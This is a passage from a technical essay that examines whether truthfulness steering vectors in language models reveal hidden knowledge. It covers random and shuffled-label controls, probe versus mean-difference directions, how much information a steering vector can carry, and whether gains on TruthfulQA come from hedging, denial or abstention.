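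Steering with the random vector raised the score by 0.7 points, and steering with the mean-difference direction raised it by 11.8. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for the random vector and about 5 for the mean-difference direction. The 11-point lead is therefore a little more than twice the larger standard deviation, which is good evidence but not overwhelming.

Tuning each direction's strength separately is fair in one respect, because a single fixed strength would have favoured whichever direction it happened to suit. But with separate tuning, the mean-difference vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than ten times as much as the random one did. Li and colleagues note that a random push of 20 standard deviations barely changes LLaMA's behaviour. One likely reason is that random pushes in 48 heads point in unrelated directions and partly cancel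 when the model adds them up. So although the table shows that this random vector did little to improve truthfulness, the vector also had little effect on anything else.

### Equal length or equal side effect?

The simplest way to make two vectors comparable is to give them the same length. However, a model's predictions are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, express this for small pushes as

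$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $\kappa$ is the side effect, $v$ is the direction, $c$ is the strength of the push, and $F$ is a matrix (the Fisher information) that records how sharply the predictions respond to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$, and then one of them disturbs the model far more. Luo and colleagues therefore fix $\kappa$ and adjust $c$ for each vector until it has the required side effect on neutral prompts.

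One study used Qwen3-14B to test a mean-difference vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken claim. It compared this vector with 320 random vectors matched for side effects, measuring how far each moved the model's preference in a forced choice between two answers. None moved it as far as the real vector, but the random vectors averaged 26.5% of its effect, and the top 5% achieved more than 55%. On LLaMA-7B, without matched side effects, the random vector achieved only about 6% of the real vector's gain. The models and behaviours differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the original control was too easy to beat.

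The spread among random vectors also shows why one draw isn't enough, since a single vector could have reached half of the real effect or none of it. The number of draws also limits the statistical evidence, because even if the real vector beats all $N$ random ones, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(N+1)$. Luo and colleagues used 320 draws of each kind because they had three kinds of control and a threshold of 1%. After correction for the three comparisons, 100 draws of each kind could not have given a p-value below $3/101$, or about 3%.

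### Random vectors in Zephyr and Mistral

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, compared random and truth vectors in unlearning, which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B to shift activations on hazardous biology and hacking texts along a chosen vector while keeping activations on Wikipedia text the same. Then they tested the models on TruthfulQA. Their truth vector was the weights of a probe trained on half of the TruthfulQA answers.

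On multiple choice, the random vector raised the average score by 0.1 points for Zephyr and 0.4 for Mistral, while the truth vector raised both by 6.6. Both vectors lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by similar amounts, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on LLaMA-7B. Zephyr fell from 58.4% to 55.9% with the random vector and 54.9% with the truth vector. Mistral fell from 59.6% to 53.6% and 53.0%, respectively.

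The results for written answers, which Dang and colleagues scored by word overlap with reference answers, are less clear. Mistral gained 0.8 points with the random vector and 12.7 with the truth vector, but Zephyr gained 2.0 with the random vector and 5.3 with the truth vector. When Zephyr was trained to remove a random direction from its activations instead of adding one, its score rose by about 4.1 points, nearly as much as with the truth vector. Much of Zephyr's gain in written answers could therefore come from almost any fine-tuning. The study supports the view that truth directions are special, but it doesn't test steering directly, because the researchers changed the models' weights, whereas steering adds a vector while the model answers.

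### Every random vector is nearly at right angles to truth

If a steering vector clearly beats many random vectors with the same side effect, then it isn't true that any disturbance of that size would do. The control can't rule out much more than this, because of how random vectors behave in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Dang and colleagues prove that for a random unit vector $u$ and any fixed unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions,

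$$P\big(|\langle u, v\rangle| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, typical for a seven-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$ has at least a 98.8% chance of being within 0.05 of zero. Almost every random vector is therefore nearly at right angles to the truth direction, and also to a direction for hedging, a direction for opening with "No", or any other meaningful direction. If a truth vector outperforms random vectors, it has only outperformed meaningless ones, and a hedging vector might do the same.

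Steering turned eight of LLaMA-7B's answers about superstitions from false to true, but a vector for denying or softening whatever the question suggests could have produced most of them. Five of the new answers are denials, such as that nothing happens to people who walk under a ladder, or that blood type has no correlation with success as a chief executive. Two are hedges: someone who sees a single magpie is "unlikely" to be harmed, and someone who steps on the cracks in the pavement "may" break a leg. Only the answer about smashing a mirror, that the pieces will break, is a plain positive statement.

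### A vector that followed the letter

There is direct evidence that answer format can mislead in the same way. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In these questions, A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

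The figures are changes in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, steering moved the models 4.63 towards the intended answer. After the letters were reassigned, it still moved them 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter, but between −0.97 and 2.18 towards the original meaning. The −0.97 comes from the arrangement in which C stood for "taboo", so the vectors built to favour "expected" pushed towards its opposite. The vectors had a clearly larger effect than random ones, but for the most part they favoured a letter rather than a meaning.

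Gao and colleagues also tested a version of Inference-Time Intervention in three models, and in all three it too followed the letters more than the meanings. But on a different dataset, of actions judged bad, acceptable or good, the vectors followed meaning more closely under every reassignment, so the problem depends on the task. The TruthfulQA vector of Li and colleagues came from answers written out in words, so it can't have picked up a letter in this way, but it could have picked up the wording of those answers.

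### Stricter controls

Next, the researcher can take the same pairs of true and false answers, randomly swap the labels in about half of them, and recompute the mean-difference direction. This keeps the texts and the method the same and removes only the labels' connection with truth.

Luo and colleagues ran this control on their sycophancy vector, again with 320 draws and equal side effects. Four of the shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one. The corrected p-value was therefore 0.016, which narrowly missed their 1% threshold. All four were near-copies of the real vector, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93.

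Shuffled vectors can resemble the real one. Suppose that all the pairs differ along roughly the same line. Random swaps cancel most of the differences, but the short sum that remains still lies roughly along that line. When the researcher scales it up to the standard side effect, the result is close to the original vector or its reverse. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and adding more pairs doesn't fix the problem. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing these similarities along with the p-value.

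Even a clean pass would not rule out hedging or denial. If true answers hedge more often than false ones, swapping the labels removes the link to hedging along with the link to truth. To separate the two, researchers need a direction that carries one property without the other. They could write hedged and blunt versions of the same true answers, take the mean difference between the two sets, and steer along it at a strength that produces the same side effect as the truth vector. Long and short versions of the same answers would give a length direction. If either direction produced most of the truthfulness gain, that would count against the hidden-knowledge account. Researchers could also remove the components along these directions from the truth vector and see how much of the gain survives. Neither Li and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues included a hedging or length direction in their comparisons.

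Luo and colleagues did run a simpler test for denial. A vector against sycophancy should make a model contradict users who are wrong, but not users who are right. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who had the fact right and one from a user who had it wrong. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two measures each. In all four cases, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the score a paper about such a vector would normally report. In three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model more likely to contradict users in general rather than more accurate.

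The results were different when people rated freely written replies. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and no less often when the user was right, while Qwen hardly changed. Adding questions whose true answers sound like myths could give TruthfulQA a similar test, because a model that denied everything would do badly on them.

### Why the best probe is a weak steering vector

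On LLaMA-7B, the mean-difference direction beat the probe weights by 7.5 points, but its side effect was also more than four times as large. It may simply have pushed harder. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed this ambiguity by giving every direction the same side effect on neutral sentences. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Instead of comparing two directions, they built a series that runs from one to the other:

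$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class, which describes how much and in which directions activations vary among answers with the same label. Low values of $\lambda$ give a direction adjusted for this variation, which makes a good probe. As $\lambda$ grows, the adjustment fades until only the mean difference is left.

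Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. The best probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97. For steering, they measured the answer margin, which is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the likeliest false one. At an equal side effect, the best probe moved this margin only 21% as much as the mean difference did in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. (They used random directions only in a separate experiment on types of wrong answer.)

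These percentages are less firm than the pattern behind them. The steering prompts contained an instruction to take questions literally and to say "I have no comment" when in doubt, but the texts for the probe did not. When Sadeghi and Becker left out the instruction and used one format for both, the figures became 29% for Llama, 19% for Qwen and 130% for Gemma. Gemma's figure was so high mainly because the mean difference had become less effective. It moved Gemma's margin by 0.19 instead of 0.56, so much of its earlier effect seems to have depended on the instruction to be careful. Even so, in all three models the best direction for steering lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did.

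The best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. On average, the first is 3 higher for true answers than for false ones, and the second is 1 higher. Among answers with the same label, the first number has a standard deviation of 3, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The best linear probe divides each average difference by the variance. This gives the first number a weight of $3/9 = 0.33$ and the second a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$. The probe relies almost entirely on the second number because the first is too noisy to help much. If the two numbers vary independently and follow normal distributions, this probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a probe along the mean difference.

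Steering, by contrast, has to turn a typical false activation into a typical true one, which means adding 3 to the first number and 1 to the second, regardless of noise. A push along the probe's weights changes the second number but barely changes the first, so it moves the activation only 39% as far toward the typical true one as an equally long push along the mean difference.

The real models behave roughly like this. The best probes had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and for the same side effects, a push along a probe could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one along the mean difference. From such figures, Sadeghi and Becker predicted that the best truthfulness probes would steer 33–38% as strongly as the mean difference. That prediction is somewhat too high for Llama and Qwen and much too low for Gemma.

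The weak steering effect of probe directions is therefore not evidence against hidden knowledge, since geometry predicts it even when the probe and mean-difference directions concern the same property. But the mean difference, which steers more strongly, is also less selective. It includes everything that differs on average between the true and false answers, even features that are unreliable signs of truth. For example, if the true answers contain more denials, the mean difference also includes a component for denial.

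### Does the model use the direction itself?

A vector can pass all these controls and reliably make answers more truthful even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent truth. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which examines a technique called subspace patching. The researcher runs a model on two inputs and replaces the part of one activation that lies along a chosen direction with the corresponding part of the other. If the output changes to match the other input's, the direction appears to carry the property in question.

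To see what can go wrong, suppose a model has two internal numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second strongly influences the output but is always 0. The model as described makes no use of whether a statement is true. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of component causally disconnected and the second dormant.

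Now patch along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, going from a false statement, $(-1, 0)$, to a true one, $(1, 0)$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal, and adding that difference to the false one gives

$$(-1,\,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\,1)$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The patch has used a difference that the model ignores to switch on a component that the model never otherwise uses, and this makes the diagonal falsely appear to represent truth. Replacing the whole activation reveals the error, because $(-1, 0)$ then becomes $(1, 0)$ and the output stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also describe a case in which patching along a direction works, where earlier research had already established which part of the model held the feature.

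*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that the danger is greater when researchers train a direction to maximize its effect. Such a direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation, which suggests that some of the effect doesn't come from the network's own processing. Keeping the change small doesn't prevent the problem, since the patch in the example is shorter than the natural difference between the two activations.

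Mean-difference vectors are safer in this respect because a component that is always 0 has the same average for true and false answers, so it contributes nothing to the difference. But these vectors can still combine components that vary with truth but are ignored by the model with others that affect the output but reflect wording. They can also push a model into states it never reaches by itself. At strengths of 15 or 20 standard deviations, as in the experiments on LLaMA-7B, they almost certainly do, and the model's behavior in such states may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

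However, some effects don't require large pushes. Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects more than a hundred times smaller than the 0.27 on LLaMA-7B. In their main experiment, the mean difference still multiplied the odds of the true answer against the most likely false one by about 1.4 to 1.8.

Removing a direction is a better test of whether a model uses it than adding one. If a model relies on the direction to answer truthfully, it should become less truthful without it. Dang and colleagues trained their models to remove the truth direction from their activations, and multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA fell by 14.0 points for Zephyr and 4.7 for Mistral. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. But removing the truth direction also lowered the models' MMLU scores by 6.4 and 9.4 points, compared with less than one point for the random direction. The models may have lost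 something they need for multiple-choice questions in general.

### Flipping the verdict both ways

Some truth vectors also work in reverse. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four chat models whether to support or reject each statement in a series, so that some verdicts were true and others false. They computed the mean difference between the activations for true and false verdicts on 80% of the statements. On the rest, they pushed the activations towards truth or falsehood and checked whether the model's "Yes" or "No" switched.

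In Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, at least 98% of verdicts switched in every condition but one, where 71% did. In Qwen, the figure ranged from 11% to 100%. These results use the most effective layer and strength for each condition, so they look better than results from a setting chosen in advance would. Adarsh and colleagues report no random-direction control for this experiment. Every switch also went against the instruction in the prompt, so some may have happened because strong steering disrupted the model's ability to follow instructions.

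Even if we accept the result, it shows that steering can control the model's verdict, not that the model knew the fact. Steering toward truth produces true verdicts, but reversing the direction produces false ones. If the true verdicts showed that the model had already known the truth, the false verdicts would also show that it had believed the falsehood.

Counting the switches separately for true and false statements would be more informative. To correct the model's verdicts, the same vector has to change "Yes" to "No" on false statements and "No" to "Yes" on true ones. Because the vector is fixed, it can do both only if something in the model's activations already distinguishes the two kinds of statement. A vector that only pushed the model toward "No" would fail on the true statements, but it would still switch nearly every verdict in a dataset of mostly false statements. Adarsh and colleagues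 combine all the switches into one percentage, which doesn't show whether the vector worked on both kinds of statement.

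## Can a steering vector supply knowledge the model lacked?

The strongest argument for preserved knowledge also relies on the vector being fixed. Li and colleagues add the same vector to a layer for every question, and they test it on questions they didn't use to compute it. Such a vector can't hold separate answers to hundreds of unseen questions. So when the steered model gives one true answer about mirrors and another about cold weather, the difference between them must come from the model and the prompts.

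The argument needs both premises. A fixed vector could in principle hold many answers, just as a phone book is the same for every reader but lists a different number for each name. But a vector computed from some questions can't hold the answers to unrelated ones, however large it is, in the same way that a phone book compiled in Leeds won't list people who live in York.

### What goes into the vector

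In one experiment, Li and colleagues computed the steering vector from only 5% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which is about 41 questions and 300 labelled answers. Each true-or-false label carries at most one bit of information, so the labels carried at most about 300 bits. They used another 5% of the questions to choose the steering strength and the number of attention heads, which added a few more bits. Steering then raised LLaMA-7B's true-and-informative score by 13 percentage points, or very roughly 95 of the remaining 735 questions.

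The vector itself has room for much more. It consists of 128 numbers for each of 48 heads, or about 98,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The data, rather than the vector's size, limit what it can contain.

The words of the answers supply data as well as the labels, because they also affect the activations. If many of the true answers mention scientific evidence, their average will shift towards talk of scientific evidence. But about 130 of the 300 answers are true, so each contributes less than 1% to that average, and anything peculiar to one answer mostly disappears.

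Li and colleagues also found that truthfulness leveled off early as they added training questions. If the vector worked by storing facts, adding more questions should have kept improving truthfulness.

### A rule instead of answers

A model can't learn anything about global warming from answers about magpies, but those answers can convey a rule that works for both topics. On TruthfulQA, a model could answer many of the questions correctly by denying the popular claim. It would have to recognise the claim, which it evidently can, since it repeats the claim when unsteered, but it wouldn't have to represent the claim as false.

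The rule shows a gap in the argument for preserved knowledge. Whatever differs between the answers still comes from the model and the prompt. But the model may be supplying what people say about mirrors, and the vector may be supplying the instruction to deny it, neither of which amounts to knowing that the superstition is false.

Picking out a rule takes little information, since ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a single label can sometimes provide all ten bits. If only one of the 1,024 rules predicts that a certain answer is true, and the label turns out to be "true", that label identifies the rule. Such cases are rare, and a true-or-false label can't provide more than one bit on average, but 300 labels are still far more than a simple rule needs.

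One result counts against denial as the whole explanation. The TruthfulQA vector also raised LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam covering 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%. MMLU's questions don't generally depend on popular misconceptions. But random guessing scores about 25%, so the model wasn't far above chance, and a vector that happened to correct a bias in how it chooses among options could also produce a gain of this size. Li and colleagues suggest that the gain is larger than on the trivia sets because MMLU's questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's.

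### Near-duplicate questions

The held-out questions may not be entirely new. The benchmark has about 21 questions per category, and if two of them are nearly the same, a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. For example, *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 409 for testing. If a test question has one near-duplicate and the split is random, the duplicate has a 40% chance of being among the 326 training questions.

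Near-duplicate questions probably explain little of the gain in the 5% experiment, where any given near-duplicate had only a 5% chance of being in the training data. Even if all 735 remaining questions had one, only about 37 would have it in the training data, and steering gained about 95 questions. Larger groups of similar questions would raise the number above 37. But when Li and colleagues trained on half of the questions, which makes such overlaps ten times as likely, the score was no higher (42.3%, compared with 43.5% in the 5% experiment, under a somewhat different procedure). The gains also extended to most categories of question. Keeping similar questions together when splitting the data would be an easy way to check whether near-duplicates matter.

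### Vectors found by optimisation

Researchers can also find a vector by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps until the model produces the output they want. A vector found this way can supply information that the model lacked.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one trainable vector in front of a text and froze the model's weights. They adjusted the vector until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. It worked just as well for fan fiction that appeared after the model's release, which the model can't have memorised. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

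In theory a vector can hold even more. If it has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each, and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the longest sequence of arbitrary tokens it can specify is

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

In theory, a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Llama-3.2-1B, which has these dimensions, reached 512. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, a vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty about a book passage, about 16 times as much information as the 300 labels could carry.

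*ReFT* (2024) comes closer to steering, because it changes activations inside the model. In its memorisation tests, the intervention acts on the last token of the prompt. It sets the activation's component along one learned direction to a learned value, whereas a steering vector adds a fixed amount. For LLaMA-7B, this requires 4,097 trained numbers. They were enough to make the model recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but only up to 128 random tokens. The model had very probably seen *Alice* in training, so the intervention may have needed to do little more than trigger recall of text the model had already memorised.

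A second test is a counterexample to the claim that a fixed intervention can't hold many answers. The prompts differed only in an ID number, and each ID's answer was a random token. A single trained intervention reliably produced the right tokens for up to 256 IDs. The model can't have known these answers beforehand, because the pairing was random. Its later layers respond differently to the same intervention depending on the ID in the prompt, and training found an intervention that made these responses produce the right tokens.

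However, all 256 IDs were in the training data. A 257th ID would have its own random token, which the intervention could not reveal. So even an optimised vector can't contain the answer to an unrelated held-out question.

A mean-difference vector probably uses very little of this capacity. Gradient descent repeatedly compares the model's output with the target and corrects the vector, and *ReFT* made 1,000 passes over its training data. The mean difference is calculated once, without using what the model writes after steering, so the calculation involves no search for the unusual vector that produces the target output for 256 prompts. Researchers could measure how much the mean difference stores by pairing questions with random answers, computing the vector from those pairs, and counting how many of the answers the steered model produces.

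Some truthfulness methods optimise their vectors. Zhan and colleagues describe one, LoFiT, that learns them from preferences between answers. If a vector was optimised, success on its training questions is not evidence that the model already knew the answers.

### Vectors that depend on the question

Other methods vary the steering rather than applying one fixed vector. Zhan and colleagues list examples including LITO, which adapts the strength of steering as it goes, and TruthFlow, which generates a vector to suit the context. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of directions for each head. It sorts the activations for true answers into two to six clusters, does the same for false answers, and pairs each false cluster with a true one. Each pair gives one direction, from the false cluster to the true one. While the model answers, the software picks the direction that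 best matches the current activation. On TruthfulQA, this raised the true-and-informative rate by 9.9% on average over the best fixed method.

If the steering direction is chosen separately for each question, that choice could convey an answer with very few bits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its response by asking a stronger model yes-or-no questions. With ten replies or fewer, it closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The method of Wang and colleagues picks one of six directions separately in dozens of heads, and each pick can convey up to 2.6 bits.

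The source of those bits matters more than their number. Wang and colleagues' method chooses a direction based on the model's own activation, so the choice adds no outside information about the question. But the directions themselves come from labelled answers, and they could amount to several rules, such as one for superstitions and another for history.

A vector generator with its own trained weights raises a more serious doubt, because training can store facts in those weights. Even a simple trained formula works much better when it can use the activation. On four arithmetic datasets, *ReFT* reports an average of 31.3% for LLaMA-7B when the intervention added a constant, and 42.6% when it depended on the activation. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) builds on this kind of intervention to control a model's knowledge without changing its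 weights. If a method can add new facts to a model's answers, we can't tell from a true answer whether the model had the fact before steering.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

If a tiny amount of information is enough to bring out an ability, the model probably had most of that ability already. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Instructions for doing arithmetic would not fit in 208 bits. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised accuracy to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions make the model absorb irrelevant detail, while a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded.

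Donoway and colleagues turn the idea into a measure, excess description length (EDL). They train a model on one example after another, and before each step they record how many bits it would take to tell the model the correct label, given its current predictions. From the total, they subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the finished model:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

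Here $p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label $y_i$ for input $x_i$ after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss per new label. The difference estimates how much the model learned that carries over to new examples. It is about zero when the labels are random.

Two models can end up equally good even though one had far more to learn. Suppose each sees 100 yes-or-no labels and ends up needing 0.1 bits per label. The first needs a full bit for each of the first 10 labels and 0.1 bits for each of the rest, which makes 19 bits in total. Subtracting 10 bits (0.1 for each of the 100 labels) leaves an EDL of 9 bits. The second needs a full bit for each of the first 80 labels, so its total is 82 bits and its EDL is 72 bits.

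In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication cut the information needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can elicit much of an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

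Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how short a program with access to a model can be and still reach a given score. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. No one can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so figures like this are upper limits on it, and a large one wouldn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

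*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors match the maths performance of models fully fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and infers that such training amplifies latent skills. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering vectors improved an image generator more than the full training did. The inference to latent skills is less secure here than when only 13 numbers are trained, because *ReFT* shows that a few thousand trained numbers can store a good deal of new information.

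By these standards, Li and colleagues' use of 300 labels looks much more like eliciting than teaching. To teach hundreds of unrelated facts, they would have needed examples of each. But the measures don't identify what the labels elicited. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL doesn't measure knowledge in any philosophical sense, and that better predictions can come from statistical regularities. They also note that models learn the format of an answer quickly, from few examples. A habit of denying popular claims could take as few labels to elicit as knowledge of the facts.

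### Two ways to the same score

According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifiers of computations that a model already performs. A toy model shows why amplification alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that an answer's score is the sum of a knowledge term and a wording term, and that each question has one true and one false answer. The false answer also has a head start of 1.5, because people repeat it so often. The true answer then leads by

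$$m = a\,k + b\,w - 1.5$$

where $k$ is how much more the model's knowledge favours the true answer, $w$ is how much more its taste in wording does, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the two terms. The model answers truly when $m$ is positive. Take 100 questions of four kinds:

| Number of questions | $k$ | $w$ | $m$ unsteered ($a=b=1$) | $m$ with $a=2$ | $m$ with $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
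| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **True answers** | | | **30** | **50** | **50** |

Doubling either weight raises accuracy from 30% to 50%. Doubling $a$ corrects 20 answers where the model's knowledge already favoured the truth, while doubling $b$ corrects 20 where the model has no knowledge of the answer. A mean-difference vector may well raise both weights, because the true and false answers used to compute it differ in both respects. With $a$ and $b$ both at 1.6, accuracy reaches 70%, and half of the gain is on questions where the model has no knowledge of the answer.

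A constant vector can favour a wording more easily than it can amplify knowledge. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next token $t$ by comparing the activation $h$ with a fixed vector $u_t$. Leaving aside a final rescaling, adding a steering vector $v$ gives

$$u_t \cdot (h + v) = u_t \cdot h + u_t \cdot v$$

The extra term, $u_t \cdot v$, is the same for every question, so a vector added at this point can make "No" more likely only across all questions, whether or not it is true. To favor "No" only where it is true, the vector has to be added earlier, so that later layers can combine it with what the model has computed about the question. Li and colleagues steer earlier layers, so their vector could work either way.

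The toy model also suggests how to tell whether steering increases the weight of knowledge or the weight of wording. If a question has no popular falsehood, the head start is zero. If the model also slightly disfavours the wording of the true answer ($k = 1$, $w = -0.75$), it still answers correctly without steering, with a lead of 0.25. Doubling the weight of knowledge increases the lead to 1.25, while doubling the weight of wording produces a deficit of 0.5, so the model gives the false answer.

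## Could steering be changing style, hedging or willingness to answer?

A steering vector can also raise a truthfulness score by getting the model to say less. Under TruthfulQA's rules, a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Uninformative answers also count as truthful. For example, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror" when Lin and colleagues asked it what happens if you smash a mirror.

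The best model tested on TruthfulQA was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Of its answers, 58% were true but only 21% were both true and informative, so 37% were true but uninformative. The person tested gave true and informative answers to 87% of the questions. Changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often its answers were true, but not on how often they were both true and informative.

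Hedging is harder to spot. "Smashing a mirror brings bad luck" is plainly false, but it is less clear what would make "Smashing a mirror may bring bad luck" false. Under the benchmark's rules, expressions of uncertainty count as truthful, and a hedged answer can still count as informative.

### How much of the original gain was evasion?

With steering, the share of uninformative answers rose from 7.4% to 16.5% for Vicuna, another version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. These figures come from dividing the combined true-and-informative score that Li and colleagues report by the share of true answers, which gives the share of informative answers. That share was 92.6% (51.5/55.6) without steering and 83.5% (74.0/88.6) with it.

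The same calculation works for their other models. Each cell shows two percentages, first for the unsteered model and then for the steered one.

| Model (questions used to find the vector) | True | Combined score | Informative (derived) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (5%) | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 96.5 → 88.6 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| LLaMA-7B (half) | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 96.5 → 93.8 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
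| Alpaca (half) | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99.4 → 97.7 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna (half) | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 92.6 → 83.5 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

In the 5% experiment, LLaMA's share of true answers rose by 17.5 points. If every uninformative answer counts as true, the increase in uninformative answers explains about 8 of those points. It explains 9 of Vicuna's 33-point rise, but fewer than 2 of Alpaca's 34. Refusing to answer therefore explains little of the headline result, which is for Alpaca.

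The multiple-choice scores are more troubling. A model writes nothing in this format, so it has much less room to evade the question, yet LLaMA's accuracy rose by only 0.2 points in the 5% experiment. Larger gains were possible, since worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 32.5%. When Li and colleagues used half the questions to find the vector, steering raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, still far less than the gains in written answers. However, multiple-choice accuracy misses some improvements, because a question counts as correct only if the model ranks a true answer first.

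Li and colleagues counted "I have no comment" replies and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as they made the steering stronger. The vector probably pushes the model somewhat towards abstention, because "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions and is therefore labelled "true".

They argue that the combined score still rises even though it penalises empty answers. They also compared steered and unsteered LLaMA-7B answers by hand, without knowing which was which. The automatic judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it favoured either version. They say this is because steering doesn't drastically change the style of the text.

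The defence rules out indiscriminate refusal, but the combined score can still rise when a model avoids questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions informatively and gets 50 right, for a score of 50%. If it then says "No comment" on 20 of the questions it got wrong, 70% of its answers are true and 80% are informative. Its score rises to 56% (70% × 80%), although it gives no more correct answers. If it abstained on 20 questions at random, its score would fall to about 48%. For LLaMA in the 5% experiment, selective abstention could explain at most about 4.5 of the 13 points gained.

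Most of the gain in the combined score comes from informative answers. That doesn't rule out an effect from hedges and denials, which can count as both true and informative. Small changes in style can also matter, since adding "may" to a sentence can change whether it is judged true.

### Steering can also make a model more willing to answer

Later experiments show that steering doesn't always make models more evasive. Wang and colleagues applied Inference-Time Intervention to six chat models and counted the answers that were both true and informative, which avoids the problem with multiplying averages. Their figures also imply that almost every uninformative answer counts as true.

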